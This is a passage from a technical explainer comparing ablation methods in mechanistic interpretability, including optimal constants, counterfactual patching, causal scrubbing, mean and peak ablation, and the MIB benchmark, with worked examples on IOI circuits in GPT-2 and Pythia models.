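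Li and Janson used a learning rate of 0.002 for the constants and between 0.01 and 0.15 for the edge probabilities. They discarded the constants after the search. For the final evaluation, they trained new constants for 10,000 batches, starting from the means, so that circuits from every algorithm were treated the same way.

### Constants trained before the search

*MIB* avoids retraining by fitting its constants in advance, with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 20 prompts and at most 1,000 steps per component. The constants no longer depend on the circuit, so algorithms that need fixed replacement values can use them.

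*MIB*'s cross-entropy loss can reward a constant for moving the predictions away from the full model's. If the full model gives the correct name, "Mary", a probability of 49% and a constant raises this to 60%, the cross-entropy falls from 0.71 to 0.51, so *MIB*'s training would favour that constant. Under the original definition, the same change adds at least 0.02 to the loss, because the ablated model no longer matches the full one. This matters most for components such as the Negative Name Movers, which lower the correct name's logit. Training on correct answers favours constants that suppress this effect, while the original definition favours constants that preserve its average strength.

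Training the constants separately is a further departure, with the same drawback as in the example with two equal components. A circuit's gap then depends partly on how well those constants happen to work together.

### What the search costs

Computing means requires no gradients, and one set of runs gives the means of all components. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts. Counterfactual patching needs one additional run per matched prompt to get the replacement values for every component, but someone has to design the prompts. Optimal ablation doesn't need matched prompts, but its constants have to be trained. Even with *MIB*'s limit of 1,000 steps per component, training constants for the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small could take up to 156,000 steps for a single task.

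Computing the constants can add little time to a circuit search. Li and Janson report that uniform gradient sampling takes about one to two hours on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, similar to ACDC. Comparing many finished circuits takes more compute, because each circuit needs its own constants, whereas the same set of means can be used for all of them. Li and Janson cut the training from 10,000 batches to 200 when they evaluated a large number of random circuits.

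Peak ablation is an alternative that takes little compute and needs no training. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed it in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) for the individual numbers in a head's output before $W_O$, which they call neurons. They record a neuron's values over a dataset, sort them into narrow bins, and replace the neuron with the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reason that a neuron stays near a default value unless the input contains something relevant to it. Most of the neurons they examined were centred on zero, where the peak, the mean and zero are close together. Some had two peaks away from zero, so their mean could fall at a value they rarely took.

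To compare the methods, Pochinkov and colleagues ablated random sets of attention neurons in three language models and a vision model, ViT. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct with half of the neurons ablated. The last column gives the best result from resampling with values recorded on random or generated inputs.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
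| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 27.0% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 24.8% |
| ViT Base | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but it beat mean ablation by only one or two percentage points. With 90% of the neurons ablated, however, RoBERTa kept 11.2% accuracy with zeros and only 6.4% with peaks. In ViT, the differences between the three constants were well within the variation between random sets of neurons.

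Pochinkov and colleagues did not test trained constants. A peak is not guaranteed to be close to the optimum, because the method does not measure the effect on the loss. In the sigmoid example, where a component is 0 or 10 equally often, the two peaks give gaps of 1.06 and 3.34, and the best constant is a value that the component never takes. But for the component that outputs −1 or +1 and matters only through its square, either peak is optimal, and gradient descent from the mean may never reach one.

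## What each method counts as absence of information

Optimal ablation counts a component's information as absent when the component has the same value on every prompt in the dataset, whereas counterfactual patching counts it as absent when the component's value no longer distinguishes the prompt from its matched partner. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses another criterion in its method for testing explanations of neural networks. The method replaces the component's value with its value on another input, drawn at random from those that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

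| Method | Replacement value | What it can still have in common with the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Resample ablation | Value on a random prompt from the task | Whatever all the task's prompts share |
| Optimal ablation | One constant fitted on the task | Whatever all the task's prompts share |
| Counterfactual patching | Value on the matched prompt | Everything that doesn't depend on the edited tokens |
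| Causal scrubbing | Value on a random input that agrees on the feature the component supposedly computes | That feature, and whatever the whole dataset shares |

### Causal scrubbing

To use causal scrubbing, a researcher first writes the explanation as a graph of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that takes three numbers. According to the explanation, node A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, node B checks whether the second does, and node D checks whether either test succeeded. Under this explanation, the third number and another node, C, are irrelevant.

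The first numbers in the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both exceed 3, so if the explanation is right, we can run the model on one input with A's value from the other. We can't do this with B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. We can do it with D, because at least one test succeeds on each input. C can take its value from any input.

The full algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such swaps in a single run, choosing a new random input at each step. The explanation passes if the model's loss hardly changes. Resample ablation is the special case where the explanation is that one component doesn't matter.

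A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, so it is less likely to pass. Redwood Research tested an explanation of three attention heads in a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, the explanation scored 88% or 84% when it specified what some of the heads read, and 72% when it specified this for all three. One of the method's developers later commented that they didn't really know what such numbers meant.

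### Marginal and conditional replacement

Earlier research on feature importance, which measures how much a prediction depends on each of a model's inputs, faced the same choice. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 methods that measure this by removing inputs. Their replacements range from zeros and blurred pixels to random draws. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists what a feature's absence means among the assumptions that such studies should report.

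Suppose that a model predicts income from age and years of work experience, and we want to remove age for a 60-year-old with 40 years of experience. Marginal replacement draws an age from the whole population, so the model may see a 25-year-old with 40 years of experience. Conditional replacement draws an age only from people who have 40 years of experience. If $x_S$ are the features we keep and $X_{\bar S}$ the ones we remove, the average predictions are

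$$\text{marginal: } \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad \text{conditional: } \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the case for marginal replacement in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that setting one of a program's inputs is an intervention, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. Conditioning instead treats the value as an observation, from which we also learn about any correlated inputs.

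In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. The two features are always equal, and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose that both are 1. If we know neither feature, the expected prediction is 0.5. With conditional replacement, keeping only $x_2 = 1$ raises it to 1, because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The paper scores features with the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. The feature $x_2$ contributes 0.5 if we add it first and nothing if we add it second, so its score is 0.25 although the model never uses it. With marginal replacement, its score is zero.

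The case for conditional replacement is that marginal draws can create impossible inputs, such as the 25-year-old with 40 years of experience, and the model's response to them may tell us little. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the related argument that marginal scores can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Conditional replacement also has a natural meaning when the model outputs correct probabilities, because their conditional average is the correct probability for someone who knows only the remaining features.

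*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that marginal replacement suits questions about what the model computes, while conditional replacement suits questions about what the features reveal about the world. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only if the features are independent. Ablation studies examine what one trained network does with a component, which favours marginal replacement. Resample ablation is marginal replacement applied to a component.

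### Why conditioning nearly fails inside a network

In conditional replacement, we would draw a new value for component $A$ from its distribution given the values of all the other components. This might seem attractive because it would avoid combinations of activations that never occur together.

In a transformer, this distribution has almost no spread because, as Li and Janson point out, the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron. If we also condition on the token embeddings, the value is fully determined, because the model computes every later activation from them. The new value then equals the old one, so every component has a gap of zero.

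Janzing and colleagues' example shows why conditioning on the remaining features is a poor way to measure importance. If we remove only $x_1$ and condition on $x_2$, we recover $x_1$, so the only feature the model uses appears not to matter.

Researchers can avoid this by conditioning on less. Wang and colleagues' mean ablation conditions on the sentence template, counterfactual patching conditions on all the tokens the two prompts share, and causal scrubbing conditions on a proposed feature, such as whether a name repeats. In each case, the researcher chooses what the replacement must share with the original, and the experiment can't detect the model's use of whatever stays the same.

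### When a replacement still reveals the original

*Explaining by Removing* proposes a formal test of removal. If two inputs differ only in the removed feature, the model's output after removal must be the same for both. Blurring an image fails this test, because large objects such as mountains remain visible. LIME, a popular method, also fails when it replaces a category in a table with a random different one, because the replacement depends on the original category.

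Some corrupted prompts fail in a similar way. One IOI corruption changes "Mary and John … John gave" to "Mary and John … Mary gave", and likewise changes a repeated "Mary" to "John". The patched value gives the opposite answer but still depends on which name the original repeated, so anyone who knew the rule could recover the original from it. Yet patching meets its own criterion, because the component now has the same value on the original prompt as on its partner. That criterion applies within each pair, whereas independence from the prompt must hold across the whole dataset.

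Replacing the names with three new ones, drawn at random and independently of the originals, avoids this problem. The patched value still depends on the template, but it no longer contains information about which names were in the original sentence or which one was repeated.

### A head that signals a repeated name

Suppose a head outputs $r$ when some name in the sentence repeats and $n$ when none does. The model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10% when the head outputs $r$, and gives each 50% when it outputs $n$.

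Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the head outputs $r$ on all of them. Optimal ablation can use $r$ as its constant, which changes nothing and gives a gap of zero, so the head looks irrelevant. Patching from a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol inserts $n$ instead. Without the head's signal, the model loses its preference for the right name, and the KL divergence is 0.37.

This is due to the dataset, not the search for an optimal constant. Mean and resample ablation over IOI prompts also insert $r$, as does patching from a prompt with new names that keeps the repetition. Causal scrubbing has the same limitation. It lets us swap in the head's output from any prompt with a repeated name if we think the head only detects repetition, and from any prompt at all if we think it does nothing. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so on a dataset of IOI prompts these are the same swaps, and we can't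 use the test to distinguish the two explanations. Redwood Research acknowledges that, in general, the method can't distinguish features that always coincide in the data.

Adding prompts without a repeated name helps. Suppose we fit the constant on an even mixture of IOI prompts and copies in which "Carol" replaces the second "John", and only this head's output affects the choice between Mary and John. If some constant gives "Mary" a probability of 70%, that constant is the best one, and the average gap is 0.10 instead of zero.

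Optimal ablation can also produce the larger gap. Suppose that another head outputs +1 for one sentence template and −1 for another, and that later layers must use this signal to locate the names. The model's probability for the correct name is 90% with the right signal, 50% with a value of 0 and 10% with the wrong signal, and it follows a sigmoid between these points. A matched prompt has the same template, so patching leaves the head's output unchanged and the gap is zero. Optimal ablation replaces the output with a single constant. If both templates are equally common, the best constant is 0, and the gap is 0.37.

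| What the head signals | Gap with a constant fitted on IOI prompts | Gap with a patch from a three-name prompt |
|---|---|---|
| That a name repeats | 0 | 0.37 |
| Which template the sentence uses | 0.37 | 0 |

Neither method removes strictly more than the other. The constant in optimal ablation can preserve what all the prompts in the dataset share, while a counterfactual patch preserves what the two prompts in a pair share.

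### Does a constant delete at least as much?

These examples conflict with a step in Li and Janson's argument for optimal ablation. When they ablate everything outside a circuit, optimal constants give a much lower loss than counterfactual patching. They write that this happens "despite reflecting a weakly stronger deletion effect", meaning that optimal ablation deletes at least as much information as patching. If so, the extra loss from patching must come from spoofing, or misleading the model.

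The claim is correct for information that distinguishes the task's prompts from one another. A constant carries no such information, while a patched value may carry some. But every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so the presence of one doesn't distinguish between prompts. A constant can preserve the information that a name is repeated, while a patch from a prompt with three different names removes it. The patch's extra loss of 0.37 could therefore come from removing information the model needs.

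Li and Janson could reply that $n$ is a false signal that no name repeats, which would make the 0.37 a case of spoofing. That reply is reasonable if later layers treat $n$ as evidence against a repetition. It is less convincing if the head is simply inactive until it detects one, because we would then also expect to see $n$ if the head supplied nothing. We can't tell which is true from the size of the loss.

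Their claim holds if every corrupted prompt is also a prompt from the task. Patching then preserves whatever all the task's prompts share, so a constant can't preserve anything the patch removes. Li and Janson's printed IOI example meets this condition because its corrupted prompt still repeats a name, but Wang and colleagues' three-name prompts don't meet it. The inference about spoofing is therefore sounder if the experiments used pairs like the printed one.

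### Best-case, typical and worst-case values

Resample and optimal ablation both insert a value that is independent of the prompt. Resample ablation inserts a typical value, while optimal ablation inserts the best available one. A researcher could also choose the worst. The earlier example, in which a component $A$ is 0 or 10 and the model gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(A - 2)$, shows how much the results can differ.

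| Choice | Replacement | Average gap | What a gap of zero would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.24 | 0.50 | Some fixed value can stand in for the component |
| Typical | 0 or 10 at random | 2.20 | The link between the component's value and the prompt doesn't matter |
| Worst normal value | 10 | 3.34 | Any one of the component's normal values can stand in for it |
| Extreme value | 100 | about 43 | Even a value far outside the normal range does no harm |

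The gap for extreme values has no upper limit here. Redwood Research rejects this kind of test. If a module's output were literally unused, replacing it with huge numbers would do no harm, but in practice doing so would destroy the model's behaviour. Researchers who call a module unimportant usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the particular input, even if the model relies on the output's usual range of values. Redwood Research regards resampling as the most direct test of this because it keeps that range and breaks only the connection to the input.

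Choosing the best value assumes that what matters is how well the model could perform without the information. The researcher picks the constant after seeing how later layers respond, and may pick a value the component never produces. This excludes harm from badly chosen values, but it also gives the model a correction it wouldn't have if the component started to output random values. Choosing a typical value assumes that such random values represent missing information fairly, and counts any disruption they cause as part of the component's importance.

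An example in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* shows that the disagreement is about what to measure as well as how to measure it. A model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean output is also zero, both zero and mean ablation make M2 look irrelevant, while resampling its output clearly hurts performance. The appendix treats this as a failure of zero and mean ablation, because the model does use M2. By Li and Janson's standard, however, a small performance gap is correct, because the model can do almost as well without M2.

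### Mean ablation in weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI encountered the case where a matched prompt shares too much with the original. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other small units that kept the loss at 0.15 when everything else was frozen at its mean over the pretraining data.

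Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation finds much more complete circuits than patching does. In one task, the model has to decide whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable name, depending on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in that line. The variable's name varies between pairs but not within them, so patching never changes it and misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. In early experiments, they found it substantially easier to get good scores with patching, but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying. They give no figures for this comparison, so their argument rests mainly on the example.

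The result doesn't necessarily extend to optimal constants, because the means came from general Python code rather than from the task. In a variant of the task, the variable is always called `current`. Gao and colleagues believe that the model still copies this name to the line that sets the variable's type and later uses it to find that line. Separate constants fitted for each position on this variant could supply the name, since it never changes. The copying step would then look unnecessary, like the head that signals a repeated name. A mean over general code is much less likely to preserve the name.

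Redwood Research objected that mean ablation produces unnatural activations, affects performance unpredictably and removes variation that the model may need. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that in this case they should usually make the circuit look worse. They also expect unpredictable effects to add noise rather than inflate the results. To guard against losing important variation, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance.

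Even so, Gao and colleagues consider some form of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence in a circuit. It tests whether the circuit still works when values that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped, and when the parts outside it are set to any value they took during pretraining. Mean ablation doesn't test what the values inside the circuit mean, and it tries only one value for each part outside. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass. When they replaced the varying values inside the circuits with two levels each, the circuits could still perform only some of the tasks. Early tests also showed that getting circuits to work with resampled values outside them was much harder than getting them to work with the mean.

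Mean ablation is not always a weaker requirement than resampling, although they call it strictly weaker. The earlier component outputs −1 or +1, and only the absolute value matters. Swapping one value for the other therefore does no harm, but replacing either with the mean of 0 does. A circuit can thus pass the test with resampling and fail it with mean ablation, although Gao and colleagues' experience suggests that the opposite result, passing with mean ablation and failing with resampling, is more common.

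## Do the methods agree? Measurements on components and circuits

Two methods that remove different information in theory may still rank a real model's components in nearly the same order. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, first by ablating single components and then everything outside a circuit. Others have compared replacement values on larger models or repeated an experiment with a second method to see whether the result holds.

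### One component at a time

Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately on IOI prompts, using six methods. These were zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, counterfactual patching, and counterfactual mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over the corrupted prompts. They then measured the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the 156 components and the ordering from counterfactual patching. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

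| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Same share, from the average gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 8.6% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 6.3% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 8.5% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% | 100% |
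| Counterfactual patching | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 11.8% |

Optimal ablation comes closest to the ordering from patching, and zero ablation is furthest from it. Li and Janson consider patching the best earlier measure of what a model loses without a component's information, so they take this agreement as support for their method. The sizes of the gaps follow the same pattern. Their logarithms correlate with those from patching at 0.908 for optimal ablation, 0.831 for mean ablation and 0.626 for zero ablation.

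The comparison covers one model and one task. It also uses a rank correlation, which gives every component the same weight. Swapping two neighbouring heads that hardly matter lowers the correlation as much as swapping two neighbouring heads at the top of the ranking. Two methods can therefore have a high correlation and still disagree about the few components a researcher would want to study.

The paper describes its corrupted prompts ambiguously, but the table also gives some evidence that they used new names and kept the repetition, as in the paper's printed example. Counterfactual mean ablation gives almost the same figures as ordinary mean ablation. We would expect this from such prompts, because a large set of them is another set of IOI prompts and has the same averages. If the prompts had used three unrelated names, the averages would have lost the repetition signal and the figures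 should differ more, at least for the few heads that detect repetition. If the prompts did keep the repetition, patching preserved the fact that a name repeats, as a constant can, which would explain part of the agreement between the two methods.

### Why the median and the average differ

For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the patching gap, so the two methods nearly agree. But the average optimal gap is about 12% of the average patching gap. Li and Janson don't comment on this difference. It probably arises because a few components have very large gaps under patching and much smaller ones under optimal ablation, though this is an inference from the figures.

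Suppose nine of ten components have a patching gap of 0.001 and an optimal gap of 0.0009, and the tenth has a patching gap of 0.3 and an optimal gap of 0.03. The median ratio of optimal gap to patching gap is 90%, but the average gaps are 0.004 and 0.031, a ratio of 12%. These summary figures are close to the real ones. Over all 156 components, the real gaps total about 4.6 for patching and 0.5 for optimal ablation. Ten components whose two gaps differ by 0.4 would account for the difference.

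The other methods show the same pattern. For the median component, the optimal gap is 33% of the mean-ablation gap, but the average optimal gap is less than 9% of the average mean-ablation gap. So the choice of method makes the most difference for the components with the largest gaps.

By Li and Janson's reasoning about spoofing, two-thirds of the median component's gap under mean ablation comes from inserting misleading information.

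### Circuits of equal size

Li and Janson next searched for circuits on IOI and Greater-Than using mean ablation, resample ablation, optimal ablation and counterfactual patching. For each method, they recorded the lowest loss that a circuit of a given size could reach. They used their own search algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, which found better circuits than the older algorithms under all four methods. With patching, for example, it found an IOI circuit of 385 edges with a loss of 0.220, while the smallest circuit that ACDC found with a comparable loss had about twice as many edges.

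At 1,000 edges, about 3% of the model's total, the best IOI circuit with optimal constants had 32% less loss than the best one with patching, 62% less than with means and 88% less than with resampling. The differences were larger for smaller circuits. Optimal constants also gave the lowest loss on Greater-Than.

By definition, no total ablation can have a smaller gap than optimal ablation, as long as the optimal constants have at least as much freedom as the values used by the other method. In the circuit experiments, mean ablation used a separate average for each token position, while optimal ablation used one constant for all positions. Optimal ablation could therefore have done worse, so its lower loss is a finding about the model rather than a consequence of the definition. The guarantee doesn't cover patching, which is a partial ablation.

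The result also depends on training the constants for long enough. In a separate check that cut training from 10,000 batches to 200, the Greater-Than circuit optimised for constants had a loss of 0.029, compared with 0.021 for the circuit optimised for patching. On IOI, the circuit optimised for constants still had a slightly lower loss, at 0.176 compared with 0.191.

### How good do hand-built circuits look?

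The methods also give different results for the circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one had 29% less loss on IOI and 42% less on Greater-Than. Under the other three methods, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built ones had 84–85% less loss on IOI and 70–84% less on Greater-Than. One of the three is counterfactual patching, the kind of intervention that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit.

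| Task | Loss of the hand-built circuit relative to the best one found, optimal ablation | Same, other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.4 times | 6 to 7 times |
| Greater-Than | 1.7 times | 3 to 6 times |

Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuits probably contain the important components, because these circuits rest on a thorough understanding of the model. If the circuits appear far from optimal under an ablation method, spoofing from the ablated parts may be inflating the measured losses. Under optimal ablation, the circuits are approximately optimal for their size, which Li and Janson count in the method's favour.

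This argument assumes that the hand-built circuits are close to right, but there is some reason to doubt this. Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that their circuit was incomplete, and they could not say what it was missing. The same pattern could also appear if optimal ablation is a less strict test. If well-chosen constants make up for missing edges, a circuit that lacks those edges will look almost as good as one that has them. Random circuits still do far worse than selected ones under optimal ablation, so not every circuit passes, but this doesn't show whether the test can distinguish a good circuit from one that lacks a few important edges.

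### A better measure or an easier test?

Low loss doesn't show which method is better, because optimal ablation sets its constants to minimise loss. A comparison has to check whether these constants give the circuit help it shouldn't have.

Li and Janson think the constants can't give the circuit information about which name to output, because they are the same for every prompt. They also think the constants add no new processing, since the circuit's components apply the same operations as before.

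But if the rest of the model is irrelevant to the answer, the circuit should also work when the other components take values from unrelated prompts. Optimal ablation is an easier test of that stronger claim than resampling, because the circuit has to work with only one set of values for the other components, and the researcher finds those values by training on the task with the circuit in place.

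Li and Janson also defend optimal ablation by its usefulness, for example in reading predictions from a model's intermediate layers. Their "optimal constant attention" lens takes the residual stream at the last token after a given layer and replaces the output of every later attention layer at that token with a trained constant. The later MLP layers still run, but no more information can arrive from earlier tokens, so the resulting prediction shows how much of the answer was already present at that point. In GPT-2-XL, the lens's divergence from the full model fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48. The tuned lens, an existing method that trains a linear map for each layer, did not get that low even at the last layer. This is partly expected because the new lens keeps more of the original model. However, when the researchers altered the intermediate vector, the new lens's prediction also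 matched the change in the model's prediction better than the tuned lens's did. On text classification with correct examples in the prompt, predictions from earlier layers can be more accurate than the model's final output, and the new lens increased this advantage on 12 of 15 datasets.

### MIB's comparison of replacement values

*MIB* compares the methods on more models and tasks. Its circuit track uses one search method, edge attribution patching, and varies the replacement values used in the search. It then tests every resulting circuit with counterfactual patching. For IOI, the corrupted prompt replaces the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, as in the earlier example with "Carol".

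The benchmark scores a circuit $C$ by the share of the logit difference that it recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. To avoid depending on one circuit size, the benchmark computes $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The performance ratio is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best. The first rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the model, while the second rewards circuits that behave like the model.

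A third test uses a small transformer trained to implement a known, simplified IOI circuit. The score is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Scoring requires no ablation, so the test doesn't favour any one replacement value by design.

The benchmark leaves out any method that would take more than a week to run, so it includes optimal constants only for GPT-2 small, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and the small known-circuit model. Besides IOI, the benchmark tests the Qwen model on simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object.

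| Model and task | Score | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Distance (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| | Performance (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | Distance | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| | Performance | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Distance | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
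| | Performance | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Known circuit, IOI | True edges ranked higher | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual values score better on distance in all three cases, though the margin is large only for GPT-2 small. They also score better than means in all 11 combinations of model and task in the benchmark, including those with larger models such as Gemma-2-2B (0.06 against 0.25 on IOI) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.01 against 0.04).

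Results on the performance ratio are less consistent. A search whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model still scores about 0.25, because the calculation draws a straight line between the results at 50% and 100% of the edges. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, counterfactual values score close to this minimum, while means and optimal constants both reach about 0.7. On multiple choice in the same model, counterfactual values do well, and means and optimal constants score near the minimum. Counterfactual values beat means in nine of the 11 combinations.

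Testing with counterfactual patching favours circuits found with counterfactual values. *MIB* describes this advantage as expected because the search and the test resemble each other. On the known circuit, where the test doesn't involve patching, counterfactual values come last of the three. But the difference between 0.73 and 0.78 is small and comes from a single network with six layers and four heads per layer. The search method made far more difference there. When every search used counterfactual values, scores ranged from 0.28 for patching every edge individually to 0.81 for a more accurate version of attribution patching.

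Some of these rankings also change with new test data. On a held-out set of multiple-choice questions, optimal constants had a distance of 0.11 and counterfactual values had 0.12, which reversed their order. Each test set for this task has only 50 questions. On held-out IOI sentences with new names and objects, the performance ratio in Qwen-2.5 fell from 0.71 to 0.34 for means and rose from 0.70 to 0.75 for optimal constants.

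These results aren't a direct test of Li and Janson's method, because the benchmark fits its constants to the correct answers and separately from the circuit search. They don't show how well a joint search for the circuit and its constants would do.

### Circuit scores depend on the method

A fixed circuit's score also changes with the replacement values, as Miller and colleagues warned in 2024. In Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation*, some circuits for completing Python documentation score 0.00 under mean ablation. Two circuits' scores are therefore comparable only if researchers tested both circuits in the same way.

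Broad conclusions have depended less on the choice of method, as in Li and Subramani's study of whether circuits are specific to their tasks. A pattern across tasks can persist even if the individual scores change.

### A large effect and a small one under three methods

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports one finding that holds when the method changes and another that may not. The researchers asked whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. They had models copy a word from a meaningless sequence. The model sees five words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that samples words by their natural frequency. Using ACDC, they found three circuits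 for each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in total.

The circuits for different bands contained different edges, which could suggest that the models handle rare words differently. To test this, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added the edges unique to one condition's circuit. If those edges do something specific to rare words, adding them should improve accuracy on rare words more than on common ones.

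For most of their work, they replaced activations with values from a corrupted sequence, in which random words from the same band stand in for the five repeated words. They call this resample ablation, but it is a form of counterfactual patching because each corrupted sequence is matched to its original. They then repeated the test with averages over corrupted sequences and with zeros. The table shows how much the added edges raised accuracy on their own band and, on average, on the other bands. A value of 1 means 100 percentage points.

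| Model | Patching: own / other | Mean: own / other | Zero: own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

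The edges help on every band, and this effect is large. The improvement on other bands was 81–97% of the improvement on the edges' own band with patching, and 66–96% with means. Both methods therefore support the main conclusion that these edges are mostly general-purpose, even though only one band's circuit included them.

The small effect, the extra benefit on the edges' own band, was only two or three percentage points with patching, but it was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the patching procedure produces this effect, because it disappears with zero ablation and is no longer significant with mean ablation.

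The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it sounds, because zero ablation reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. The most informative case is Pythia-160M, where the edges raised accuracy by 0.127 both on their own band and on the others.

Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was five to seven percentage points. This was larger than with patching, but it was not statistically significant because the results varied more. When the researchers added a fifth band of very rare words, the advantage was positive in all three repetitions for every model. However, in the three largest models, the shared edges alone gave almost no accuracy under mean ablation, so the researchers measured the improvements from a baseline near zero. Together, the results from the three methods leave it uncertain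 whether the small advantage is real.

### Edges, nodes and repeated searches

The effect of the replacement value also depends on how much of the model the researcher replaces. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the shared edges in two ways. The strict test keeps only those edges, while the lenient test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the set. With patching, the shared edges in Pythia-1.4B had 12% accuracy in the strict test and 97% in the lenient one. With zeros, the three largest models kept at most 0.5% accuracy in the strict test but 35–90% in the lenient one. A study that used only the lenient test could therefore conclude that zero ablation does moderate damage, even though it destroys the behaviour in the strict test.

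The same study shows why differences between circuits are hard to interpret. When the researchers ran the same search three times on new samples from the same band, only 21–27% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average about as accurate on another sample's data as on their own (ratios of 0.99 to 1.02), so many different sets of edges can apparently support the same behaviour.

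Suppose a search with optimal constants and a search with counterfactual values produce circuits that share only a third of their edges. This could mean that the two methods give different accounts of how the model works, but circuits from two runs of the same search might overlap just as little. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to repeat each search on new samples and test every circuit under both methods.

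## Removing information at the input: noise, token swaps and learned constants

A researcher can also remove information before it enters the model, by hiding some of the prompt's tokens, and then test which components can restore the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach causal tracing and uses it to look for where a language model stores facts. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, and its results depend on how the researcher hides the tokens.

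### Hiding the Eiffel Tower

Suppose that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". Causal tracing takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store all activations.
2. Hide the subject, "Eiffel Tower", by altering its token embeddings, and run the model again. The prompt still asks for a city, but the probability of "Paris" drops.
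3. Repeat the second run with one component set to its stored value from the first, and see how much of the probability returns.

If much of it returns, the component's value contains enough information about the Eiffel Tower for later layers to answer.

Li and Janson express the result as a share of the lost probability. Let $\xi(X)$ be the prompt with its subject hidden, and let $[\cdot]_Y$ be the probability of the correct answer $Y$. The recovery for component $A$ is

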